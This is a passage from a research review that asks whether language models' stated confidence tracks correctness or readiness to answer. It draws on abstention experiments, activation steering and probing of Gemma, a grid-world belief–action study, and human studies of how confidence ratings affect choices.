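The Phase 2 prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, although every question had one. It told the model to choose 5 if it saw no clearly correct option, and added that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The implied thresholds therefore show how cautious the models were under this prompt, and a different prompt could produce different thresholds.

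The wording also lets option 5 mean "none of the above". A model might choose it to indicate that the award winner isn't on the list, rather than that its own answer would be unreliable. Low confidence in the four names would predict that choice too.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, reduces both problems. Models answered first. A later prompt showed them their answer and asked whether to give it to a user or abstain, so abstaining no longer competed with the other options. With a version of this prompt that left out the cautionary wording, the models abstained less often, but still more often when their answer was wrong than when it was right.

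Even with the cautionary prompt, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the questions, so Kumaran and colleagues excluded it from the analysis. Their finding that confidence predicted abstention in every model therefore applies only to models that abstained often enough to study. Llama behaved more like the models Wang and colleagues tested in RiskEval, which kept answering however large the penalty. The two findings are compatible because a model can be more likely to decline the questions it is least certain about without declining more questions when the stakes rise.

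### Changing Gemma's activations

Phases 1 and 2 show only a correlation between confidence and abstention. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's residual stream as it processes text. The residual stream is a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds its output to. If a pattern in these numbers represents confidence, adding more of it should make the model behave as though it were more confident. Steering requires access to the model's internals, so they used Gemma 3 27B, whose weights are public.

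To find the pattern, they recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt. They used only questions that Gemma had answered correctly, and for each one they calculated the margin

m = (highest confidence in options 1 to 4) − (confidence in abstaining).

They drew 25 questions from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, keeping the chosen option numbers roughly balanced in each group. They subtracted the low-margin group's average activations from the high-margin group's to get the "high confidence" direction, and reversed its sign to get the "low confidence" direction. They scaled the vector to 3% of the size of the residual stream, multiplied it by a strength between 0.5 and 2, and added it at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

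Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions without steering. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. Gemma's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the high-confidence steering, which implies that about 51% of the additional answers were right. Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained, but the answers it withheld under low-confidence steering were only somewhat less accurate than those it still gave.

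### Does the direction isolate confidence?

In the high-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in its answer and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differ both in how sure Gemma was of its answer and in how close it was to choosing 5, the option to abstain. A vector that represented only the inclination to choose 5 would separate the groups just as well, and adding or subtracting it would change the abstention rate.

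Kumaran and colleagues built the vector from Phase 2 activations so that it would capture confidence as the model uses it when deciding whether to abstain. They found that high-confidence steering raised the probability of the best real option as it lowered that of abstaining, with a correlation of −0.89 between the two changes. But the probabilities of the five options must add up to 1. Before steering, the best real option averaged 0.37 and abstaining 0.25. If steering only cut the probability of abstaining to 0.10, and the freed 0.15 went to the real options in proportion to their existing probabilities, the best option would rise to 0.44 without any change in Gemma's confidence about which of the four answers was right.

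A more direct test would measure the best option's share of the probability given to the four real options, which stays at 0.49 in this example. If steering raised that share, it would be affecting Gemma's confidence in one answer over the others as well as its willingness to answer.

Kumaran and colleagues found that adding and subtracting their vector had opposite effects, which grew with its strength, so steering is unlikely to have merely disrupted Gemma. But they don't report a comparison with random vectors of the same size, which would show how much of the effect is specific to this direction.

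The follow-up study has stronger evidence. Kumaran recorded Gemma 4 31B's activations just after it answered and derived from them a direction linked to its stated confidence. Later, adding this direction to the model's activations changed how often it abstained. No prompt had mentioned abstaining when the original activations were recorded, so the direction can't simply represent a preference for one of the listed options. It might still represent a general readiness to stand by an answer.

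The follow-up is not an independent replication, and no other team seems to have published one so far. The original study tested four models from 2024 and 2025, which are well behind the strongest models of 2026, and its prompts asked for a single number with no reasoning. The follow-up includes four reasoning models, which also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, but its steering experiment covers only Gemma 4.

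### What the mediation analysis adds

Kumaran and colleagues next used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, to study how steering changed Gemma's choices. They used two mediators. The first, the shift in confidence, was the change in the best real option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The second, the shift in decision rule, was the change in how likely Gemma was to abstain at the same level of confidence in its best answer.

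The effect through each mediator is the product of two regression slopes. Each unit of steering strength moved confidence towards the real options by 0.11, and each unit of that shift changed the log-odds of abstaining by −5.15. Their product, calculated before rounding, is −0.55. Kumaran and colleagues therefore attribute 67% of steering's total effect of −0.82 to shifted confidence. The changed decision rule contributes −0.22, or 26%, and a direct effect of −0.32, or 39%, remains. The shares add up to more than 100%, which can happen in a logistic model, so they can't be read as parts of a whole.

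The 67% says little about whether steering acts on confidence, because this mediator is almost the same thing as the outcome. Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so it abstained whenever the margin *m* was below zero. The shift in confidence is simply the change in that margin:

m with steering = m without steering + shift in confidence.

Whatever steering does inside Gemma, it can change the decision to abstain only by changing *m*, so a vector that only pushed Gemma towards or away from option 5 would also appear to work through confidence. The estimate is probably below 100% because the regression omits the unsteered margin and attributes part of the effect to the other mediator. Controlling for question difficulty raises the estimate to 71%, but doesn't address the overlap between mediator and outcome.

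The analysis also doesn't fully separate confidence from the decision rule. Its measure of the decision rule holds constant the probability of the best real answer, but not the probability of abstaining. If steering makes abstaining (option 5) less likely, the analysis can therefore count the same change as both a shift in confidence and a shift in the rule.

Phase 3 shows that a fairly small change to Gemma's intermediate layers can control whether it answers or abstains. It doesn't show whether the change affects Gemma's confidence that its answer is right or its readiness to give one.

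### Stated confidence as a separate predictor

The analyses so far use log-probability confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also had each model rate its confidence in its Phase 1 answers in words, in a separate prompt, and tested whether these ratings helped predict abstention in Phase 2. The last two columns below show how much pseudo-R² rose when they added one kind of confidence to a regression that already contained the other kind and the three rival predictors.

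| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, log-probability confidence | Gain from adding stated confidence | Gain from adding log-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.546 | 0.746 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 | 0.631 | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.043 | 0.087 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 | 0.703 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Yet it improved predictions of abstention for all four models, and for Gemma and Qwen it contributed more than log-probability confidence did. The correlation between the two confidence measures was only 0.32 to 0.43. Recalibrating the stated ratings to match accuracy cut their contribution by more than two thirds for Gemma and DeepSeek and increased it for GPT-4o and Qwen. The contribution remained statistically significant for all four models.

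The ratings can't have influenced the choices directly, because the Phase 2 prompt didn't include them. More likely, some internal state affects both. Kumaran takes this view in the follow-up study and explicitly does not claim that the reported confidence itself causes the later decision.

Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a state in Gemma's Phase 1 activations just before it gave its answer. They trained linear probes, which are simple models, to predict two measures of confidence from the activations. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in log-probability confidence. Adding either measure to the activations as a predictor did not noticeably improve predictions of the other.

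The result for log-probability confidence is unsurprising, because the model computes its output probabilities from its activations at that position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this dependence to rank ways of measuring uncertainty, and internal states carry more information than output probabilities in that ranking. The result for stated confidence is more informative, because Gemma had not yet given its answer or been asked to rate it.

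Gemma's activations also contained information about abstention that neither confidence measure captured. The two measures together predicted Gemma's Phase 2 choices with an AUROC of 0.72. After Kumaran and colleagues controlled for both, the activations still predicted the choices with an AUROC of 0.77, even though they were recorded when Gemma could not abstain. Controlling for the full set of answer probabilities lowered the AUROC only to 0.75.

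This extra information doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right. A probe trained to detect correct answers reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and the part of its signal not explained by the two confidence measures predicted abstention no better than chance. Kumaran and colleagues don't settle what the information is, but it could be a kind of confidence that both measures miss, or a tendency to answer or abstain that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

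## What does the stated number measure?

A confidence prompt asks for the probability that an answer is correct, and policy consistency and regret are both calculated as if the reply were that probability. But a model that replies "90%" may be reporting something else, such as how ready it is to give the answer rather than withhold it. The two usually rise together, since a model has more reason to give an answer it rates as probably right. They are unrelated if the answers a model is ready to give are no more likely to be right than the ones it would withhold.

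### Rating an answer, then deciding whether to give it

Kumaran's two-stage follow-up study also tested which of the two the stated number follows more closely. Models first answered a question. A separate prompt then had them rate how likely their answer was to be correct, either by choosing one of ten classes or by giving a whole number from 0 to 100. Finally, they chose whether to give that answer to a fictitious user. Neither the first prompt nor the rating prompt mentioned abstaining, and none of the prompts named payoffs.

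Four models answered questions from SimpleQA and from MMLU-Pro, a set of science and technical questions with ten options each, without reasoning first. For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for how well it separated right answers from wrong ones and another for how well it separated the answers a model later gave from those it withheld. Kumaran calls the second AUROC minus the first the decision–truth gap.

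| Model and questions | Stated confidence: right or wrong | Stated confidence: given or withheld | Log-probability confidence: right or wrong | Log-probability confidence: given or withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
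| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence here is the rating in ten classes. In every row, it predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness, while log-probability confidence showed no consistent gap between the two. Both kinds of confidence predicted the choice about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.74 for stated confidence and 0.73 for log-probability confidence. They differed mainly on correctness, where the averages were 0.59 and about 0.70. Stated confidence therefore has the larger gap mostly because it is worse at identifying correct answers.

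The gap also appeared in four models that reason before answering, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Think. It was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16.

### What the gap can show

A number that measured only the chance of being right could produce the same gap. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 50%, and both figures match its accuracy exactly. It withholds every answer rated 50%. Its ratings predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.74, because one in ten of the 90% answers is wrong and half of the 50% answers are right. The gap is 0.26, as large as the largest in Kumaran's main results.

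Kumaran recognizes this problem and uses a further test. For each model, Kumaran regressed the stated rating on log-probability confidence and kept the residual, the part of the rating that the regression did not explain. Kumaran argues that if the rating is just an imprecise estimate of correctness, the residual should be noise and predict nothing. If the rating also reflects commitment, the residual should predict the later choice but not correctness. The results matched the second prediction. For ratings in classes, the residual predicted the choice in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.49 for correctness.

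So the ratings and the choices share something that has little to do with accuracy. It need not be commitment, because a mistaken estimate would have the same effect. For example, a model might overrate any answer containing a famous name. It would give these answers high ratings and pass them on to the user, though they are right no more often than its other answers. The residual would then predict the model's choices but not its accuracy, even though each rating would still be the model's estimate of being right. Only errors that affect the rating but not the choice would behave like the noise in Kumaran's argument.

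In several cases the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that answers with lower residuals were right more often. Kumaran takes this reversal as evidence that the residual can't be extra information about correctness. Some of the reversal is a by-product of tied ratings. When two answers have the same rating, the regression subtracts more from the one with higher log-probability confidence, so the residual ranks them in the opposite order to log-probability confidence.

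The effect is clearest in Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro, where 292 of 296 were exactly 100. Log-probability confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for correctness there, and the residual had 0.215, close to the 0.20 that reversing the log-probability ranking would give. Kumaran leaves this case out of the main comparisons, but less extreme ties also lower the residual's AUROC for correctness elsewhere. Ties can't explain why the residual predicts the choice, because they lower its AUROC for the choice too.

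Kumaran also used linear probes on the activations of the two Gemma models, just after the answer and before any prompt about abstaining. The probes predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94 in Gemma 4 and 0.95 in Gemma 3, but predicted whether the answer was correct with only 0.66 and 0.64. A probe at the end of Gemma 4's question, before the options and the answer, reached 0.68 for abstention. Much of the tendency to give or withhold an answer therefore seems to form while the model reads the options and produces its answer. The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence, because activations would probably predict the model's own choice better than correctness, which depends on facts the model may not have, whatever the stated number measures.

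### When the number forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might already have an estimate by the time it finishes answering. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B on general-knowledge questions. Their prompt had a line break between the answer and the request for a confidence rating. Gemma's activations at the line break can't depend on the later request, so if they already contain a confidence estimate, Gemma must have formed it without being asked.

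The researchers steered Gemma's activations at different positions. Adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break raised the rating Gemma then gave, and adding a "low confidence" direction lowered it. These effects were strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but in layers 30 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that Gemma stores an estimate at the line break and moves it to the colon in later layers.

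In another experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's representation with an average taken from other questions. High ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly recovered the ratings. To check that the line break held confidence and not just the answer's content, they also swapped these activations between questions. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the opposite swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Swaps between answers of similar confidence caused some disruption but no comparable shift.

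The recovery was only partial, so there may be other routes to the rating, and in the main experiments Gemma was told not to reason. Still, there is good evidence that Gemma doesn't construct its rating from scratch when asked. The state it forms just after answering could also be the source of both its ratings and its later choices, which would fit the steering results from Gemma 4.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found that the stored state explains much of the variation in ratings that token probabilities don't explain, which they interpret as a richer evaluation of the answer's quality. But in the two-stage study, the part of the rating that log-probability confidence didn't explain did little to predict whether answers were right, which makes that interpretation less secure. The type of question may matter, because Gemma 3's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 on the general-knowledge questions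 and 0.56 on SimpleQA.

### How seeing an answer changes confidence in it

A confidence estimate formed with the answer can still change afterwards. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city. In a second turn, they gave the models made-up advice, attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was left blank. The researchers also either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, the main model, answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions. The researchers measured confidence from log-probabilities, not from a stated number.

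Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When given opposing advice, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. It never changed its answer when the first answer was shown and no advice was given.

Displaying the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, although the display added no information about the city. This is the clearest evidence that a measure of confidence can reflect commitment to an answer. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect, because in a task about which of two numbers was even, the model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when researchers had replaced its own answer with a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when its own correct answer was displayed.

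Gemma's confidence did govern whether it switched. When its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, Gemma switched almost every time below a certain level of confidence and seldom above it. The level at which it switched half the time was 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for 60% and 0.96 for 70%. Bayes' rule gives a standard to compare these with. If the model has confidence *c* in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the first answer is right with probability

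c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a].

After opposing advice, the probability that the model's first answer is right is above one half exactly when its initial confidence, *c*, is greater than the adviser's accuracy, *a*. The model should therefore switch when its confidence is below 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 for advisers with 50%, 60% or 70% accuracy, respectively. Advice with 50% accuracy is no better than chance and shouldn't affect the model's confidence, but Gemma gave it about as much weight as advice with 77% accuracy should get. On average, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule after opposing advice, and 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice.

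These results suggest another explanation for the decision–truth gap. In Kumaran's two-stage study, models were shown their previous answer both when they rated their confidence and when they made their decision. For models that didn't reason, log-probability confidence was measured earlier, as they answered. If seeing its own answer raises a model's confidence more on some questions than on others, that rise would affect both the rating and the decision but not the log-probability confidence. Researchers could test how much of the gap comes from this by measuring log-probability confidence again with the answer displayed.

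### What gets lost on the way to the number

Even if a model forms an informative estimate, its stated number may convey little of it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and internal confidence in 30 models from three families. It measured internal confidence using the model's output scores on eight classification tasks and semantic entropy on two tasks with free-form answers. Researchers calculate semantic entropy by sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups.

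Stated and internal confidence were only weakly associated across questions, on average. The association was stronger on easier questions and in stronger base models. Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, often raised stated confidence. It sometimes strengthened the association, but it also widened the gap between the levels of stated and internal confidence and worsened calibration. Prompt cues about attitude inflated stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. Showing models example scores could preserve some of the ranking, as long as the models didn't keep giving the same few scores. The paper concludes that stated confidence loses information about internal confidence, and that it can keep some of the ranking but its level is unreliable.

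Part of the loss may come from models imitating how people talk about confidence. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) suggested this after finding that early chat models mostly gave multiples of five between 80% and 100%. Gemma 4's run of 100s on MMLU-Pro is a more recent example of stated confidence that hardly varies. A model can state such a number even when its activations contain a better estimate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites experiments in which linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, on questions where stated confidence was close to chance.

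A weak association between the stated number and output scores has two possible causes. The number may reflect the model's internal estimate poorly, or it may accurately report something that output scores don't measure, such as the state that Gemma forms after its answer. Comparing the number with output scores can't show which cause is responsible.

### Reporting a wall and walking into it

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the same question for actions instead of answers. In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid written as text. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 200 attempts and 3,194 decisions.

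They estimated what the model believed by training probes to read its position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open from its activations. Together these gave a probability for every possible state of the game. They estimated what the model wanted by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for values of states that would make the observed moves likely. The belief–action gap of a move *a* is then

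R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))].

Here T(s, a) is the state reached by making move *a* in state *s*, *g* is the inferred value of a state, and E averages over states using the decoded probabilities. The gap is regret, calculated from a decoded belief instead of a stated one.

Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model is in state A and a 20% chance that it is in state B. Moving right is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, an average of 1.6. Moving up is worth 1 from either state. If the model moves up, its belief–action gap is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. A player who knew the true state could average 1.8 by moving right in A and up in B, but the gap excludes this extra 0.2 because it depends on knowing the state.

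The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning, and 0.268 after reasoning. The model's decoded beliefs didn't become sharper. The probes identified the exact position in states they hadn't seen in training 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The value of knowing the true state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring moves into line with beliefs without improving the beliefs.

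This conclusion is less certain because the values were inferred. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made without reasoning and another to the moves made after it. On new states, the first set predicted 29.2% of moves, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four, and the second predicted 45.2%. Values that predict a model's moves well also tend to make those moves look like good choices, so part of the fall in the gap may reflect a better fit. The result also comes from one model on one grid layout with fixed rules. Finally, the model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations.

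Three decisions come closest to a contradiction, and they don't depend on inferred values. In each, the model chose a direction blocked by a wall, but when the researchers asked about the same grid in a separate query, it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. These three come from 13 decisions chosen mainly for their failures, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

A larger set of measurements supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked six yes-or-no questions about the current state at many points during the model's reasoning. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between correct and incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. But Okcu and colleagues point out that a separate query may bring out information that the model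 didn't use when it chose a move.

The model's preference for a move also depended heavily on the text of its reasoning. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct, the model always switched to that move if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7. At 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. As with Gemma and the city latitudes, the model was less likely to follow contrary advice when its preference was stronger.

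### When is a choice inconsistent with the number?

The model that reports 60% confidence and answers despite a ten-point penalty has made a mistake by its own estimate if 60% is the probability it assigns to being right. If 60% instead measures how ready it is to stand by the answer, the choice doesn't contradict the number, because the decision threshold applies to probabilities, not readiness. The choice may still be bad, but we would have to judge that from the model's accuracy rather than its stated confidence. Agreement between the number and the choice is also less impressive on this reading, because both reflect the same readiness and should be expected to agree.

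RiskEval doesn't settle whether stated confidence measures a model's estimate that it is correct or its readiness to answer. A higher penalty should lower the readiness but not the estimate. Stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, as an estimate would, but the models also kept answering, so their readiness may not have changed either. A better test would use a model whose choices respond to payoffs, such as GPT-5.6 Terra in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, and ask for its confidence at each penalty. If its confidence fell along with its readiness to answer while its accuracy stayed the same, the number would be measuring readiness.

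At most, the stated number reflects a general readiness to answer, which the wording of a later prompt can raise or lower. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 72% of its answers under Kumaran's cautionary prompt and 35% under a neutral one. The confidence ratings came from an earlier prompt and were the same in both cases, so they also can't be reports of one fixed decision.

If the stated number largely reflects habitual wording, a model's choices can look inconsistent only because it uses the scale differently. A model that uses 95% for fairly high confidence may have a sensible threshold at 97%. A fair test therefore checks whether any cut-off on the model's own scale separates the answers it gives from those it withholds, and whether that cut-off rises with the penalty for wrong answers.

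Some findings hold under all three readings. An observer could use GPT-5-nano's fairly well calibrated confidence on GPQA Diamond as a probability, whatever process produced it. By answering anyway, the model failed to use that information, though it didn't necessarily act against its own estimate. A report that a path is blocked is even harder to reinterpret, because it states a fact about the grid and can't be a measure of readiness. It remains unclear in that case whether the model took the fact into account when it chose its move.

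## Does asking for a confidence rating change the choice by itself?

To compare a model's choices with its stated confidence, researchers have to ask for the confidence, and asking might itself change the choices. Psychologists have the same worry about people, and call it reactivity when reporting confidence changes the performance or choice that the report is about. Someone who declines more questions after merely being asked how sure they are is showing reactivity, whereas someone who does so after being told to "answer only if you're 90% sure" is following a rule.

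### Slower decisions and sometimes worse ones

In 2003, Petrusic and Baranski had people make simple perceptual choices with and without confidence ratings. According to the review by Double and Birney (2019), *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, people took longer to decide when they had to rate their confidence. Accuracy didn't change significantly, but error rates were higher with ratings on 80% of the stimuli, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real loss of accuracy.

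A rating that comes after a decision can still affect it, because people know the rating is coming and have already rated earlier decisions. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, cite a 2001 experiment in which such ratings lengthened decisions by 23–24%. They then tested the effect of deciding and rating at the same moment. Students saw two squares of dots for 0.16 seconds, one with 45 dots and the other with 55, and said which had more. In some blocks of trials they clicked "left" or "right". In others they chose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", which combined the decision and the rating in one click. The second of the three experiments also had blocks in which students decided first and then gave a rating.

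| Experiment | Measure | No rating | Rating afterwards | Rating with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (40 students) | Accuracy | 78% | – | 75% |
| 1 | Response time | 1,167 ms | – | 1,550 ms |
| 2 (40 students) | Accuracy | 79.2% | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 2 | Response time | 1,413 ms | 1,412 ms | 1,696 ms |
| 3 (80 students) | Accuracy | 76.5% | – | 72.8% |
| 3 | Response time | 1,447 ms | – | 1,847 ms |

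Giving a confidence rating at the same time as the decision lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. Giving the rating afterwards had no detectable effect, even on speed, which conflicts with the older experiments. Double and Birney suggest that the lack of a time limit, or switching between blocks with and without ratings, may explain the difference.

Four buttons might be harder to use than two, so in the third experiment half the students waited 4.5 seconds between the dots and the buttons, long enough to make up their minds first. Rating their confidence didn't lower these students' accuracy. Double and Birney infer that judging confidence draws attention to other evidence, such as beliefs about one's own ability, which doesn't help in comparing dots. But the dots had vanished by the time students responded, so any second judgment might have prolonged the decision and left them relying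 on a fading memory. Using the four buttons to collect a judgment about something other than confidence would test this.

### The word "confident"

On harder problems, rating confidence has sometimes improved people's performance. In a 2017 study, Double and Birney gave students Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. Students who rated their confidence after each item scored higher than those who didn't, and took no longer. In a second experiment, with older adults, the ratings helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt people who weren't, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability. Opposite effects like these can cancel out in an average, which may be one reason results in this field are mixed.

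A rating might have these effects by reminding people of what they think of their own ability. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, tested this with a rating unrelated to the problems, which asked whether two squares were the same colour. It affected performance only when its wording included "confident". An ordinary confidence rating also had no effect once that word was removed. At least on these problems, the wording seems to matter more than examining one's own answer.

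The 2019 review also describes null results, including one for general knowledge questions, which resemble many of the questions researchers ask models. Managers in a study that asked for confidence ratings did worse on the matrices than managers in a study that didn't, although they did better on the easy items. Both findings come from comparing separate experiments, so differences between the groups may have affected them.

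Participants in the dot and matrix experiments had to answer every item, so the results show how ratings affect the quality of answers, but not whether ratings make people more willing to decline to answer.

### Stating beliefs before a game

Economists have tested the effect on choices more directly, by asking players what they expect others to do before the players make their own choices. They often use the public goods game, in which each player decides how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally. Suppose there are four players, and each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. A contributed token then returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor, so someone who cares only about their own payoff should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

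In Croson's (2000) experiments, players who first predicted the others' choices contributed less in a public goods game than players who made no prediction. They also cooperated less in a two-player prisoner's dilemma. In both games, each player does better by not cooperating. By contrast, Gächter and Renner (2010) found in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments* that, in a repeated public goods game, players paid for accurate predictions contributed more than players who made unpaid predictions or none.

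Asking players to predict the others' contributions could plausibly lower or raise their own. It may lead them to work through the payoffs and notice that keeping the money always pays more. But many people are willing to contribute if they expect others to, and the question may bring that expectation to mind.

Rutström and Wilcox (2009) had people play repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Asking for probabilities and paying for their accuracy changed how people played, but only in the early rounds and only for players whose payoffs differed greatly between outcomes. Asking players what they expected, without payment, had no such effect. Rutström and Wilcox suggest that thinking hard about the opponent substituted for experience, which would explain why the difference faded. They also estimated each player's beliefs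 from the opponent's past moves, and these estimates predicted choices better than the players' stated beliefs did.

Paying players for accurate predictions can also distort play by giving them a second way to earn. A player who is paid to predict an opponent, and whose moves affect what that opponent does, may choose moves that keep the opponent predictable even if others would earn more in the game. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) studies when researchers can avoid such problems. It cites a 2024 experiment by Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel in which incentives for accurate beliefs affected play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but suggests that the cause may have been cognitive rather than financial. The survey *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) also discusses hedging, in which players use the payment for their prediction as insurance against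 a bad result in the game.

A model usually gets no separate reward for stating its confidence, so asking for a rating is unlikely to change its choice by distorting its incentives. Asking could still change how the model thinks about the question.

### What a model has read when it chooses

A model's choice could be affected by the request for a confidence rating or by the rating itself. The rating can affect the choice only if the model writes it first. But if the prompt asks for both at the outset, the request can affect the choice in either order, because the model reads it before deciding. People in the rating experiments likewise knew that a rating was coming. To rule out both influences, researchers can ask for the rating in a separate query, as Kumaran and colleagues did, or add the request after the answer is complete, as in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025).

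In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, the model stated its confidence before choosing, so the stated number could have affected the choice. In RiskEval, the model gave its answer before its confidence rating, so the choice could have been affected only by the request for a rating and any number in the model's reasoning.

Asking for the confidence rating before the model answers also changes what the rating measures. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes the probability that a model will solve a problem, given only the prompt, from the probability that a particular answer is right, given the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. A model might expect to solve 40% of problems of some kind but be 95% sure of one solution after checking it. The earlier rating is suitable for deciding whether to attempt a problem, and the later one for deciding whether to submit an answer. If a model drafts an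 answer and rates it before deciding whether to submit it, it can use the better-informed rating in that decision.

A rating can also affect decisions later in the same conversation. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that complex prompts to reconsider could make models less likely to change their answers, especially when they followed a request for a confidence score. Giving a score may have made the models more likely to keep their answers, but the wording of the prompts may also have contributed.

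### Do models respond to confidence already in the text?

There is good evidence that language models respond to confidence statements written by someone else. In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers added text expressing confidence or doubt to the context of reasoning models, which then either answered a question or delegated it. The models answered more often after confident text and delegated more often after doubtful text. The effect appeared in Qwen, Gemma and GLM models on two sets of multi-step reasoning questions. DeepSeek and MiniMax models moved in the same direction, and the largest differences between the two kinds of text exceeded 60 percentage points. In a check with three models, two question sets and three random seeds, all 18 differences had the same sign.

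But whether the added text changed a model's behaviour on a question was only weakly related to whether the model could answer that question unaided. Such text can change how many questions a model answers without much improving its choice of which to answer. A model's own rating might do better because it would vary from question to question, but only if it tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

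Models may treat their own statements differently from supplied ones. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in games where the best move depended on what the opponent was likely to do. The models chose better when the procedure made their belief about the opponent explicit before the move, and better still when the prompt gave them the same belief as a fact. When they failed to act on a belief they had worked out themselves, they had either overlooked it or revised it while choosing, and GPT-4 revised its beliefs more often. Both models are more than three years old, but the result shows that a belief can appear in the text before a choice without determining that choice.

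### Models asked and not asked for confidence

RiskEval can't show whether asking models for their confidence changes how often they abstain, because it reports no results from prompts that ask only for a decision. Wang and colleagues write that they used such prompts alongside others that also asked for a confidence score. However, both prompts in their appendix ask for confidence, and the second differs only in telling the model to use that confidence when deciding.

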